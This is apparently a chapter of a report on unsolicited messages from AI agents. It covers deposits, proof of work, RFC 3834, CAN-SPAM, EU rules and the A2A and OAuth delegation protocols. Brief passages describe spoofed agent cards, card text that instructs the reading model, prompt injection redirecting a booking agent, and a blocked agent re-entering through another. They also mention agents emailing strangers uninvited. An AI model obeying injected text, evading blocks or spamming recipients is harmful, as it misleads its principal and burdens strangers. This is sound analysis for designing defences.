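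| With a 20-cent deposit | 10 messages, 9 answers | 10,000 messages, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed in advance | $2 | $2,000 |
| Deposits lost | $0.20 | $1,998 |
| Average cost per message | 2 cents | 19.98 cents |
| Deposits lost per answer | About 2 cents | $199.80 |

The seller of $20 reports in the opening example made $10 on every thousand emails, so 10,000 emails would earn $100. The seller would have no reason to send them if it meant losing $1,998 in deposits. Even with a 2-cent deposit, the seller would lose $199.80, which is more than the $100 profit.

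Unlike limits on each sender, deposits also work when the messages come from many senders. The forty iLands agents that wrote to Jeff Sebo would have needed forty deposits. A charge per page has the same advantage on the web, but visitors pay it even when the site's owner welcomes the visit.

Returning the deposit for any answer is a serious weakness when the recipient is an agent, because agents answer too readily. If an agent replies to 99% of its messages, even if only to decline politely, a 20-cent deposit costs the sender a fifth of a cent on average. A seller could write to 10,000 such agents for $20 and keep most of its profit. The refund should therefore depend on whether the message was worth reading, which somebody has to judge.

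### Outbidding the genuine senders

Sreedhar and colleagues also simulated an attacker who attaches deposits to junk. At half the required amount, the junk gained no priority. When the attacker matched the required deposit, genuine requests lost their advantage and the agent went back to reading in order of arrival. When the attacker doubled it, the agent read no genuine requests at all.

How worrying this is depends on who keeps the deposits. Suppose an agent reads 16 messages every half hour, requires a 20-cent deposit on each, and keeps the deposits on junk. An attacker who fills every place by offering 40 cents per message would pay $307.20 a day to block the inbox. No seller of $20 reports would do that, but a company might, to cut a competitor's agent off from its customers during a sale. If the agent answers the junk and returns the deposits, the attack costs almost nothing apart from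 the money tied up.

The recipient could give senders no advantage for depositing more than the required amount, but the attacker would then deposit that amount and the queue would again run in order of arrival. Raising the requirement works only if genuine senders can afford more than the attacker. The simulated agents followed fixed rules, so the experiments don't show whether either side would find a better strategy. A deposit measures how much a sender is willing to pay, which often, but not always, corresponds to whether the message is worth reading.

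### Paying with computer time

The idea of making senders do some work to contact someone predates most spam. At a conference in 1992, two IBM researchers, Dwork and Naor, proposed making email senders do a calculation, after one of them had returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1993), they wanted the calculation to be moderately hard, so that it would barely affect someone sending a few emails but would burden someone sending millions.

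Hashcash, a later and better-known version of this "proof of work", uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The sender combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, then changes that number until the hash, written in binary, begins with enough zeros. Each additional zero doubles the average number of attempts, so twenty zeros take about a million. The recipient checks the result with a single calculation. Because the address is part of the puzzle, the sender can't reuse a solution for another recipient.

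The right amount of work is hard to set. Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want another $1 for labour. If advertisers paid a tenth of a cent per email, as they once had, the spammer would break even at 2,000 emails a day. To make spam unprofitable, each email would have to require at least 43 seconds of computing. An ordinary computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, but spammers would buy machines that did the work perhaps four times as fast, which reduced the margin between legitimate use and profitable spam to a factor of about eight.

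Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day by requiring nearly six minutes of computing work per email. That limit is only about four times the number of legitimate emails the average computer sent each day.

Many people send far more email than the average. In records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the two limits would have stopped 0.6% and 1.6% of customers from sending all their daily email. On an hourly basis, the limits would have inconvenienced 5% and 13% of customers, because people switch on a computer and send several emails at once, while spammers' machines run all night. According to a 2006 CircleID post by John Levine, who writes about email policy, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers had made the scheme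 unusable.

Defenders of proof of work replied that not everyone has to do the same amount. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed requiring it only for messages that a filter flags as suspicious. Another proposal, described by Levine, gave established senders a reputation and put the burden on new ones, since a computer that had just begun sending email was more than 95% likely to be sending spam. These changes address the objection about ordinary users fairly well, but they depend on a filter or reputation system that already separates much of the spam from legitimate mail, and Laurie and Clayton expected such combinations to be complex and fragile.

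The puzzle looks like a weaker deterrent for AI agents. If computer time costs $1 a day, a 43-second puzzle costs a twentieth of a cent. The iLands example assumed that an agent spends 5 cents on finding a recipient and writing the email, so the puzzle would add only 1% to that cost.

### Attention bonds, and recipients who keep them

Loder and colleagues proposed charging money instead, through an attention bond. The recipient publishes a price for a first message from a stranger. The sender puts up that amount, and the recipient reads the message and then either keeps the money or returns it. If the bond is φ and the recipient keeps it with probability k, the sender expects to lose k × φ. A long-lost friend and an advertiser put up the same sum, but the friend can expect to get it back. Later messages between people who know each other need no bond.

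In theory, this can do better than a perfect filter. Suppose an email is worth $1 to its sender but leaves the reader 20 cents worse off in lost time. A perfect filter set up to benefit the reader would delete it. If the email is delivered and the reader keeps a 30-cent bond from the sender, the sender still gains 70 cents and the reader gains 10.

The obvious objection is that recipients will charge too much. Suppose the value of a message to its sender, after sending costs, is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1, and that the average message leaves the recipient 19 cents worse off, as in the opening example. If the recipient keeps every bond, Loder and colleagues' formulas give these results:

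| For every 100 messages sent when contact is free | Best bond for everyone | Best bond for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bond | 19 cents | 59.5 cents |
| Messages still sent | 81 | About 40 |
| Recipient's gain | $0 | $16.40 |
| Combined gain of senders and recipient | $32.80 | $24.60 |

The greedy recipient reduces the combined gain by a quarter to take a large share of what remains. With free contact, senders and recipient would together gain $31.00, so the 19-cent bond leaves them slightly better off and the 59.5-cent bond leaves them $6.40 worse off. Bonds help most against senders who gain very little from each message, as most spammers do.

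Loder and colleagues give several reasons why a recipient might release a bond anyway. A recipient can return it to show the sender that they want to hear more. A public record of refunds attracts senders who couldn't otherwise afford the risk. Senders with limited time will prefer recipients who charge less, and two people who expect to write to each other frequently save trouble by charging nothing. These reasons are convincing when a customer is choosing among suppliers, but less so when strangers write to a famous professor, whom they can't replace with somebody cheaper.

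Recipients can also lie about their interests to attract bonds. Levine, in *Attention Bonds* (2008), expected swindlers to trick people into writing to them and then keep the payments. Agents could make this easy to automate, since one operator could create thousands of them, each advertising for the services that other agents sell. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity would remove the motive, as a reviewer of Loder and colleagues' paper suggested, but it would also remove the compensation that made the reader in the example willing to accept a mildly annoying email.

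### Senders who can't pay

Levine's other objection is that a bond would burden poor senders. A couple of dollars means little to an American, he wrote, but it would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone in a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account to pay it from. A later refund doesn't help senders who can't pay the bond in the first place.

Marshall Van Alstyne, one of the inventors of the attention bond, suggested a much smaller bond of two cents in a 2006 BU Today interview, *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*. People the recipient already knows would be exempt. The internet provider would hold the money and release it unless the recipient claimed it. To the complaint that people would have to pay to speak, he replied that free contact doesn't guarantee a hearing either, because recipients overwhelmed by spam stop listening. A two-cent bond resolves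 most of the objection about cost, but not the one about bank accounts. Any business that values a moment of someone's attention at more than two cents could still reach the inbox, and Van Alstyne was happy to let such advertisers in.

Levine doubted that anyone could build the payment system. He estimated that if even one email in a hundred involved a bond, there would be about a thousand times as many transactions as PayPal then handled, and banks would also have to check all the fake bonds. This objection is strong for email, which passes between many independent providers, but much weaker for a single platform that already keeps accounts for its users.

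Two platforms have tried something similar with people. LinkedIn's paying members use credits to message strangers, and LinkedIn's *InMail message credits and renewal process* explains that a credit is returned if the recipient accepts, declines or answers within 90 days. Until January 2015, LinkedIn instead refunded credits for messages that got no response, according to Recruiter's *LinkedIn InMail changes lead to mixed feelings in recruitment industry* (2015), so a recruiter whom everyone ignored could keep writing to new people with the same credits. Recruiters disliked the change. One argued on the blog booleanstrings, in *Work Around New LinkedIn InMail Policy in 2015*, that busy people often ignore messages that aren't spam. That is true, but an unanswered message still takes time to read, and recruiters can allow for this by writing to fewer busy people.

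Since March 2025, Telegram has let its paying users charge strangers a fee for messages. Users keep the fee unless they tap a button to refund it, as Telegram's *Star Messages, Pinned Gifts, Verification Platform 2.0, and More* explains. Van Alstyne's design returned the money unless the recipient objected. Because people often leave a default alone, some polite strangers will lose their money on Telegram, and some spammers would get theirs back under Van Alstyne's scheme. An agent could decide whether to refund the fee for every message without getting tired, but its principal would have to trust its judgement about which strangers deserve a refund.

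## What email standards and the law require of automatic and unsolicited messages

Telegram and LinkedIn can charge strangers to send messages because each company runs its own network, but no one runs email as a whole. Its rules come from technical standards that mail software follows voluntarily and from laws that apply to senders. One of the standards deals with machines that keep answering each other, and it is more than twenty years older than the scheduling agents that kept thanking each other.

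### Two holiday programs that answer each other

People on holiday often use a program that automatically answers their email to say they are away. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), which the IETF published as RFC 3834, sets out how such programs should behave.

Suppose Maya emails Tom and leaves for two weeks, not knowing that he is away too. Tom's auto-reply program responds that he is on holiday. Maya's program treats this as a new email and replies that she is on holiday, which triggers Tom's program again. At one message every five seconds, the programs would exchange 17,280 messages a day, or about 240,000 before Maya gets home.

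A program that follows RFC 3834 sends its reply with technical lines like these, which mail software reads and people mostly don't see:

```
Return-Path: <>
From: Tom <tom@example.com>
To: Maya <maya@example.org>
Subject: Auto: Lunch next week
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied
```

The last line marks the message as an automatic reply. A message that a program sends unprompted, such as a nightly report, carries "auto-generated" instead. A program should not answer a message that carries either mark.

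Automatic replies are supposed to go to the return address in the first line, but that address is empty, so another program has nowhere to send one. A program should also wait several days, seven by default, before sending the same notice to the same person again. Under these rules, Maya's email gets one reply, her program detects the mark, and the exchange ends after two messages.

The rules overlap, so one program that follows them is enough to end an exchange, even if the other is old or badly written. Suppose only Maya's program follows them. Tom's program sends an unmarked reply, and Maya's program replies to it. Tom's program ignores the mark and the empty return address on that reply and writes back to the address in the "From" line. Maya's program has already answered Tom this week, so it doesn't reply, and the exchange ends after four messages.

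### Which of these rules would suit agents

The marks would be easy to adopt, because a harness can add a line to every email without involving the model. But an AI Village agent that sent email through Gmail's web page used the same form as a person, so its emails were presumably unmarked. Moore also recommends that an automatic reply give an address where the recipient can ask someone to correct a mistake. Kgomo asks for much the same from agents. The thank-you email sent to Rob Pike gave no such address.

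The rule against answering messages marked as automatic is too strict for agents that need to reply to each other. Two scheduling agents that both obeyed it could never agree on a time. Moore makes some allowance for services that people write to expecting an automatic answer, such as a calendar that takes appointment requests by email. He says such a service must prevent loops if it asks another program to reply, but he doesn't explain how. One way is the contract that Chugh and colleagues propose, which sets a fixed point at which a conversation closes.

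A limit on repeated messages works for a vacation auto-reply program because the program sends the same text every time. Agents that vary the wording of their thanks would not trigger the limit.

The holiday program in Moore's worked example uses a better version. It does not answer anyone it has answered in the past seven days, whatever the text. Counting replies is much harder to evade than comparing them, but one reply a week is too few to arrange a meeting, so agents would need a higher limit for each conversation. The harness would then have to identify where each conversation begins and ends. RFC 3834 recommends that replies include the identifiers of the messages they answer. If the harness fills these in, an agent can't start a fresh count just by changing the subject line.

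### Unsubscribe buttons and Google's count

Since 1998, standards for first messages have let a sender include a header that mail software can use to unsubscribe the recipient. A 2017 standard, RFC 8058, lets the recipient unsubscribe with one click in their mail program, without opening a web page.

Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to offer one-click unsubscribing on marketing email and to act on requests within two days. These senders must also prove that their mail comes from the domain it names, and keep the share that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. If they fall short, Gmail may reject their mail or put it in the spam folder.

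Google counts messages by domain, so it adds together what a platform's agents send. If one in five of iLands' 27,000 agents wrote to one Gmail user each day, the platform would send 5,400 messages and come under the rules. About 17 complaints a day would then put it over the limit. This gives the sender some reason to consider the burden on the recipient, r, because the platform can lose its access to everyone else by annoying a few people. The rules would not have affected Tenner, which sent seven messages from its own server.

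### A sales email under American law

In an invented case, Dana, who lives in Ohio, sells $20 reports on small firms' competitors. She tells an agent on a hosted platform to find customers, but she doesn't choose whom it contacts or what it writes. While she sleeps, the agent finds Lucy, a translator in Boston, reads her website, and emails her that two rivals charge less to translate legal documents. The email offers a full report for $20.

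The main American law is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, whose text appears in the United States Code's *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). It covers email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. That purpose is harder to judge when an agent's email opens with a useful observation. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces most of the Act, says an email that mixes advertising with other content is commercial if a reasonable reader would take either the subject line or the body as mainly a promotion. The agent's email is probably commercial, since its observation about prices is there to sell the report.

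The Act does not require Lucy's consent. Dana may email her uninvited, but the email has to meet conditions that an agent could easily miss:

| CAN-SPAM requires | How the agent might fail |
|---|---|
| An honest subject line | It writes "Re: your enquiry" to someone who never enquired |
| A clear notice that the message is an advertisement | It presents the pitch as friendly advice |
| The sender's postal address | It doesn't know Dana's address, so it leaves it out or invents one |
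| A way to refuse further email that works for at least 30 days | It runs out of money after a week and stops reading its mail |
| No more commercial email from 10 business days after a refusal | The refusal drops out of its context |

A platform could prevent most of these failures by adding the postal address and an unsubscribe link itself and keeping a list of people who have opted out outside the model. Guessing email addresses, as some of the AI Village's agents did, would make matters worse, because using software to generate possible addresses is an aggravated violation if the email is otherwise unlawful.

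Each unlawful email can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. That figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because the government skipped the usual inflation adjustment this year, as OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains. Forty unlawful emails could therefore, in theory, bring penalties of $2.1 million. The FTC, other federal regulators, the states and internet providers can enforce the Act, but Lucy can't sue under it. A state that wants damages must also show that the defendant knew of the violation, or that the circumstances made it obvious enough to imply knowledge. Dana would say she didn't know about the emails because she was asleep.

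Slawson (2024) writes in *Political Spam* that the Act had little discernible effect on the amount or kind of unsolicited email people receive. Enforcement might work better against a hosted platform, though, because the company behind it is easier to find than an old-fashioned spammer.

If the agent had phoned Lucy's mobile with a synthetic voice, it would have needed her consent first. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Lucy could sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. But a district court could now reject the FCC's ruling, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that district courts need not follow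 the agency's reading of the Act.

### The same email to Lyon

In Europe the agent's first email would probably have been unlawful. Article 13 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended (EUR-Lex, 2018), allows marketing by email only to people who have already consented, except that a business may email its own customers about similar products if they can easily refuse, both when it collects their address and in every message. Lucy has never bought anything from Dana, so this exception wouldn't apply. The consent rule protects natural persons, and each country decides how far to protect companies, so an email to a translation firm's general address might be lawful in one country and not in another.

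Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market or into service under their own name, which in this case is probably the platform. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law firm COBALT notes that amendments in July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one.

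In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) applies the duty to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate. The Commission accepts a label at the top of an email but not a mark that only software can read, so RFC 3834's "auto-generated" line would not satisfy the duty. A sentence in which the agent introduces itself as an AI informs Lucy but does not stop another mail program from replying, so an agent's email should include both that sentence and the "auto-generated" line.

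The guidelines also require an agent to disclose whom it acts for. This would help Lucy more than the label, which doesn't tell her whom to complain to. But this disclosure goes beyond Article 50's requirement that people know they are dealing with an AI, and a court might not accept it. The requirement has a firmer basis for sales emails, because the ePrivacy Directive already prohibits marketing emails that conceal whom they are sent for.

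The email needs no label if Dana properly reviews it and sends it herself. Having had the chance to review it isn't enough. This rule gives her a reason to read what the agent writes, which is roughly what Willison wanted from Sage. But a user in a hurry may approve fifty drafts without reading them and still claim to have reviewed them.

### Who sent an email that nobody chose to send?

Under CAN-SPAM, a person initiates an email by originating it, transmitting it or procuring it. Procuring an email means paying or inducing "another person" to initiate it. An agent isn't a legal person, so Dana probably didn't procure anything. She may still have originated the email through the agent, as she would have with an ordinary mailing program.

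A company that merely carries an email doesn't initiate it, but this exemption applies only if "another person" identified the recipients or provided their addresses. If the agent's choice of Lucy counts as Dana's choice, Dana originated the email and the platform carried it. Otherwise, nobody outside the platform chose Lucy, and the platform can't easily claim the exemption. Dana and the platform would therefore disagree about whether the choice was Dana's. More than one person can initiate an email, so a court could also hold both responsible.

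No court appears to have decided who is responsible for an email when an AI agent chose its recipient and wording. The nearest ruling is the Ninth Circuit's in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which treated Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, as its customer's tool. That supports holding Dana responsible, but the court was interpreting hacking laws, and Comet's customers had asked for particular purchases.

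Even so, there is a good argument that Dana is responsible. She set the task, she keeps the $20, and she can stop the agent. The FTC warns businesses that they can't contract away their responsibility by hiring another company to send their marketing, and it would be odd if using software let them do so. Otherwise people could avoid responsibility for spam by giving an agent a sales target and never checking what it sends. Congress addressed a similar problem with people who hire spammers. An internet provider can win a suit against them by showing that they consciously avoided knowing what the spammer was doing. MJ Rathbun's operator, who left the agent to answer critics on its own, would have trouble passing a test like that.

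The argument is weaker for someone who set up an iLands agent for fun and never mentioned email. They may not know that the agent can write to strangers, and may have no practical way to check each message. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, considered a related problem in its January 2026 report on agents. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's view is that end users can't always be expected to govern these systems, so suppliers may have to build in controls beforehand.

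The platform is better able to prevent unwanted email because it supplies the address and the email tool, and it alone can apply one person's refusal to all its agents. The legal definition of a sender therefore matters in practice to someone like Jeff Sebo. Under CAN-SPAM, a refusal binds the sender, meaning a person who initiates the email and whose product or service it promotes. Sebo may have to refuse forty times if each iLands user is a separate sender, whereas a single refusal would have to cover all the agents if the platform is the sender. iLands already lets people refuse email from all its agents at once through its unsubscribe link, but other platforms may not.

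Class actions in California take a simpler approach, according to Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam*. The plaintiffs argue that state law makes any company that benefits from a spam email liable, whether or not it sent the email, and they seek $1,000 per message. A court that agreed would only have to decide who gained from the email to Lucy, not who chose her. Liability would extend to Dana, and to the platform if it takes a share of her sales. It would also extend to businesses that had no idea an affiliate was using spam, which seems harsh.

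The company that developed the model is the hardest of the three to hold responsible. The case for doing so is that it can change the behaviour of many agents at once, and that a model that treats "find customers" as permission to email strangers was arguably trained badly. But the developer doesn't know that Lucy exists and didn't decide to give the agent an email account. If it had to pay for every unlawful email, it would probably restrict email for everyone, including people who supervise their agents carefully. Article 50 places the duty to disclose on providers of finished systems, and the European Commission only encourages model developers to help. A developer that sells its own finished agent is also a provider.

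The ICO's report insists that an AI's agency doesn't remove an organisation's responsibility for processing personal data (quoted in Lewis Silkin, 2026). The name and email address of Lucy's British counterpart are personal data, so somebody has to answer for the agent's research as well as its email. But the ICO expects that when several companies supply parts of an agent, it will be harder to tell who decides how the data is used and who merely handles it, according to WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*.

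### Thank-you notes, appeals and messages between agents

The email Pike received advertised nothing, so CAN-SPAM didn't require an opt-out or a postal address. The ePrivacy Directive's consent rule wouldn't have covered it either, since a thank-you isn't really direct marketing. Of the roughly forty emails Sebo received, those offering paid work most clearly fall under these laws. An agent that asks philosophical questions or requests a donation to keep itself running isn't obviously promoting a commercial product. Article 50 covers such emails to people in the EU, but it would only have required the agents to identify themselves, which many already did.

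The email industry's definitions of spam don't settle whether the AI Village's emails qualify. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* calls them textbook spam by Spamhaus's standard because they were unsolicited and automated. But Spamhaus's definition covers only substantively identical bulk email, so praise tailored to each programmer may fall outside it. The article is less certain that the emails count as spam under the guidance of M3AAWG, an industry group that fights email abuse. That guidance concentrates on bulk mail disguised as personal, and the article suggests that the agents' "Law M" procedure was a way of simulating a human sender. That suggestion seems mistaken, since the procedure only confirmed that an email had been sent.

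Lawful emails can also add up to an unreasonable number. CAN-SPAM allows 27,000 separate sellers to email Lucy once each, if each includes a postal address and stops when she objects. Congress asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, which would have let her refuse all of them in advance. The FTC advised against it in 2004, partly because spammers could have used the registry as a list of working email addresses.

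For messages that only an agent will read, the rules depend on the channel. The CAN-SPAM Act defines email by the address it goes to, so a sales pitch sent to an agent's mailbox counts as email even if no person opens it. The Act doesn't cover a post on Discord or a message inside Microsoft's test platform, because neither goes to an email address. The European Commission's guidelines exclude background exchanges between AI systems from disclosure if the output isn't meant to reach a person. If a person is reasonably likely to see the message, the agent should still disclose what it is, but a provider often can't know in advance whether one will. Disclosure would not have saved the principals in Microsoft's relay any money, because their agents already had information that the other parties were agents.

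## Protocols for first contact and for showing on whose behalf an agent acts

European disclosure rules mostly don't cover messages that only another agent will read. The receiving agent therefore depends on the protocol it shares with the sender to determine why the sender is contacting it, whom the sender acts for and how to decline. Researchers have been designing ways for programs to state their purpose since the early 1990s.

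### Messages that declare their purpose

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of an American research programme. A sender labels each message with a purpose, such as "ask-one" for a question, "tell" for a statement or "achieve" for a request to bring something about. The label is separate from the content, so the recipient can sort messages without understanding the rest. FIPA, a standards body founded in 1996, later defined a similar language called FIPA ACL, with 22 labels that include request, propose, agree and refuse. A simplified message looks like this:

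```
(request
  :sender    assistant
  :receiver  booking-agent
  :content   "reserve a room in Lisbon, 3 to 5 March"
  :protocol  fipa-request)
```

The booking agent answers with "agree" or "refuse". If it agrees, it later reports the result or a failure, and the exchange is over.

FIPA also set conditions for using each label. To send an "inform", an agent must believe the statement and must not believe that the recipient already knows whether it is true. Scheduling agents that followed this rule would have had little to send once a meeting was in both calendars, and FIPA's list has no label for thanks.

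These conditions concern the sender's beliefs and intentions, which nobody else can inspect. The computer scientist Munindar Singh made this objection in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If a hotel's agent proposes a room at €90, it commits the hotel to that price, and anyone with a record of the messages can check whether the hotel kept to it. This works well for promises, but it doesn't reveal motives. A seller can still label a sales pitch as a question, and if an agent runs on a language model, even its operator can't reliably look up what it intended.

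### A first contact under A2A

The best-known current protocol is Agent2Agent, or A2A. Google created it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched it as one of its projects that June. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers (Ghumare, 2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, but that figure doesn't measure how much they use it.

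Suppose Nora asks her assistant, an AI agent, to reserve a room in Lisbon. The assistant has the web address of a booking agent that it has never dealt with. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, it first fetches the booking agent's card, a file at a fixed place on the website:

```
https://booking.example/.well-known/agent-card.json
```

The card gives the agent's name and skills, the addresses where it takes messages, and the kind of login it requires, if any. If a login is required, the assistant has to get a credential, such as a key or an OAuth login, outside the protocol. OAuth is the system behind buttons that let people sign in to one site with an account from another.

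Next, the assistant sends its message. A2A marks a message as coming from the agent that made contact or from the one that answers, but it has no standard label for the message's purpose. The booking agent's model must work out from the text whether it has received a request, a complaint or a thank-you. It can then reply directly or open a task, which is a numbered piece of work that moves through these states:

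| State | In Nora's case | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The booking agent has acknowledged the request | Open |
| Working | It is looking for a room | Open |
| Input required | It needs to know how many guests are coming | Open |
| Authorisation required | It needs approval before it pays | Open |
| Completed | It has reserved the room | Closed |
| Failed | The reservation ended in an error | Closed |
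| Canceled | The work stopped before it was complete | Closed |
| Rejected | The booking agent decided not to do it | Closed |

The booking agent can reject a task before or after starting it. States such as "rejected" and "completed" describe the work rather than the sender's beliefs, which avoids much of Singh's objection. "Completed" is still only the booking agent's claim, but Nora can check it by calling the hotel.

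The assistant learns a good deal about the booking agent from the card but doesn't need a card of its own, so the booking agent learns only what the message and the credential contain. This suits unsolicited contact badly, because the recipient is the one who most needs to know who is writing.

A card can also mislead the agent that reads it. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes how an impostor can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that work goes to the impostor instead. Ghumare also describes cards whose descriptions contain instructions aimed at the reader's model. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a card since the organisation holding the key signed it. The assistant, or Nora, still has to decide whether to trust that organisation.

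### Consent, volume and stopping

The A2A specification does not require a sender to get the recipient's consent before the first message, and it does not define publishing a card as consent. The closest equivalent is an optional login, which an operator can use to limit messages to known partners by giving credentials only to them. An operator who does not require a login accepts messages from anyone. The card has no standard field for stating which kinds of messages the operator accepts, such as bookings but not sales pitches. An operator can write this in the description, but the sender's model may not act on it.

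A rejection applies only to one task, so the assistant could open an identical task a second later without breaking any rule. A2A has no standard message that means "don't contact me again", whereas CAN-SPAM lets recipients of commercial email require the sender to stop.

Under the specification, agents "SHOULD implement rate limiting on all operations". In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that a programmer may depart from for a good reason. The recommendation includes no number. It applies to the agent that receives the messages, and the specification doesn't limit how many strangers a sender may contact.

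The rules on stopping are firmer. A closed task can't accept further messages, so a thank-you addressed to the completed booking produces an error. The booking agent's server can return that error without running the model. This could have prevented most of the scheduling agents' 162 messages. But the assistant can send the same thank-you without the task's number, and the booking agent may then open a new task for it. If the booking agent replies without opening a task, there is no task to close. The protocol also sets no maximum number of turns, so an agent could keep asking for input indefinitely. Such limits would have to come from something like the "social harness" that Chugh and colleagues propose.

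A2A could create a new kind of unsolicited contact. For slow tasks, a client can give the agent a web address to notify whenever the task changes state. The specification recommends that agents refuse addresses inside private networks, so that an attacker can't use the agents to reach machines hidden from the internet, but it doesn't require proof that the owner of a public address wants the notifications. A malicious client could give the address of a stranger's server, and the agent would send messages there on the client's behalf. The server would have to receive each message before it could discard it.

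### How a credential can name both Nora and her agents

The booking agent now has to approach a hotel, which may reasonably ask who the agent is and whom it acts for. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) describes an extension of OAuth that can record both.

Nora first logs in to an authorisation server, a service that issues credentials, and permits her assistant to reserve rooms. The assistant passes its credential to the booking agent. The booking agent sends it back to the server, along with a credential that identifies the booking agent itself, and asks for a new one to use at the hotel. If the server's policy allows this, the new credential might contain:

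```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "nora@example.com",
  "aud": "https://hotel.example",
  "scope": "reserve-room",
  "exp": 1796428800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://booking.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the server that issued the credential, and "sub" names the credential's subject, Nora. The outer "act", short for actor, names the agent now acting for her, and the inner "act" names the agent that acted before it. The other lines give the intended recipient, the permission, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

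Jones distinguishes this arrangement, called delegation, from impersonation, in which the credential names only Nora and the hotel can't tell that an agent is involved. Perplexity's Comet works more like impersonation, since Amazon sees a customer's login and browser.

If the server signs its credentials, as servers usually do, the hotel can confirm that the contents came from that server. It can also check that the credential names the hotel, covers reservations and hasn't expired. But anyone who steals the credential can use it unless it is tied to a key that only the booking agent holds. The hotel must also trust the server, because anyone can set one up. A spammer could issue credentials that pass all these checks for people who don't exist.

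Under the standard, the names of earlier actors in a credential are for information only, and a recipient must not consider them when deciding whether to grant access. If the hotel has blocked the assistant for bad behaviour, the assistant can therefore hire the booking agent and come back through it. The hotel will see the assistant's name in the credential, but a system that follows the standard will not use it to refuse access.

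If Nora changes her mind and cancels her assistant's permission, the hotel may still accept the booking agent's credential, because exchanging one credential for another doesn't link the two. The usual remedy is to make the new credential expire quickly. In one of Jones's examples it lasts a minute, which would be long enough for a reservation but not for a week of negotiation.

### What a valid chain leaves out

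Suppose the booking agent asks 200 hotels for a discount to save Nora €10. Every signature is genuine, and the agent's credentials are valid for each hotel because she permitted it to reserve rooms. But she asked for one room, and she would probably be embarrassed to learn that it had contacted 200 hotels on her behalf. At the 10,000 tokens per call and $3 per million tokens assumed earlier, reading and answering the requests would cost the hotels $6 in total, and at least 199 of them would get no booking.

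The credential records what Nora allowed her agents to do, which is much broader than what she wanted. It doesn't contain the message, so it can't show that she approved the wording or knew about it. A dishonest hotel could also use prompt injection to make the booking agent send something else, and the chain would still be valid. MJ Rathbun's operator could have supplied a valid credential giving the agent permission to post on a blog, but it wouldn't have shown whether the operator approved a particular post.

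Narrower permissions would help. The server could issue credentials for five hotels, or for a single enquiry at a stated price. At the extreme, Nora could sign each message, and the chain would be good evidence that she wanted it sent. But signing each message brings back the human effort that agents are meant to save. That may be worthwhile for a large contract but seems excessive for a question about breakfast.

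Even Nora's signature would not show whether the hotel wanted to hear from her. A hotel that advertises rooms presumably does, but Jeff Sebo had not advertised for research assistants. The forty emails he received would have taken just as much of his time if each had carried a valid chain of delegation.

### Identity, certificates and separate channels

Chan and colleagues argue that making agents better behaved won't be enough, and they propose several kinds of shared infrastructure around agents. One kind, identity binding, would link an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. This would discourage one person from getting round limits by posing as many people.

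An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, with its own memory, tools and user. It could also connect an agent to the helpers it creates, so that someone who traces a harmful request to a helper can find the agent that assigned the task. An ID on each iLands agent would have helped Sebo only if it led back to the platform. Chan and colleagues leave open whether knowing an agent's ID should entitle anyone to contact it. If it does, anyone with a public list of IDs could contact every agent on it.

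Certificates could show a recipient which tools an agent has, how closely a person supervises it or how it handles confidential information. A hotel might accept messages only from agents whose operators review unusual requests. But some of these claims are hard to verify, and certifiers can be careless. A certificate that anyone can buy may be worse than none, because untrustworthy operators have the most to gain from it. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a TRUSTe privacy certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

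Agent channels would separate agents' traffic from other traffic. If a harmful message were spreading, like the request that circled among six agents on Microsoft's platform, a service could close its agent channel and stay open to people. A professor might publish one address for people and another for agents, and read the second once a week. Chan and colleagues aren't sure that separating traffic is possible or desirable for existing services such as email.

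Agents would also need a reason to use their own entrance. Chan and colleagues suggest giving them simpler pages and higher limits than people get. In 2025 they warned that there may not be much time, because agents will have less need of a special entrance once they can use ordinary websites well. Comet already shops on pages made for people. Better service might get agents to identify themselves on a shopping site. It is harder to see what a professor could offer, since an agent with something to sell is trying to reach the address he reads every day.

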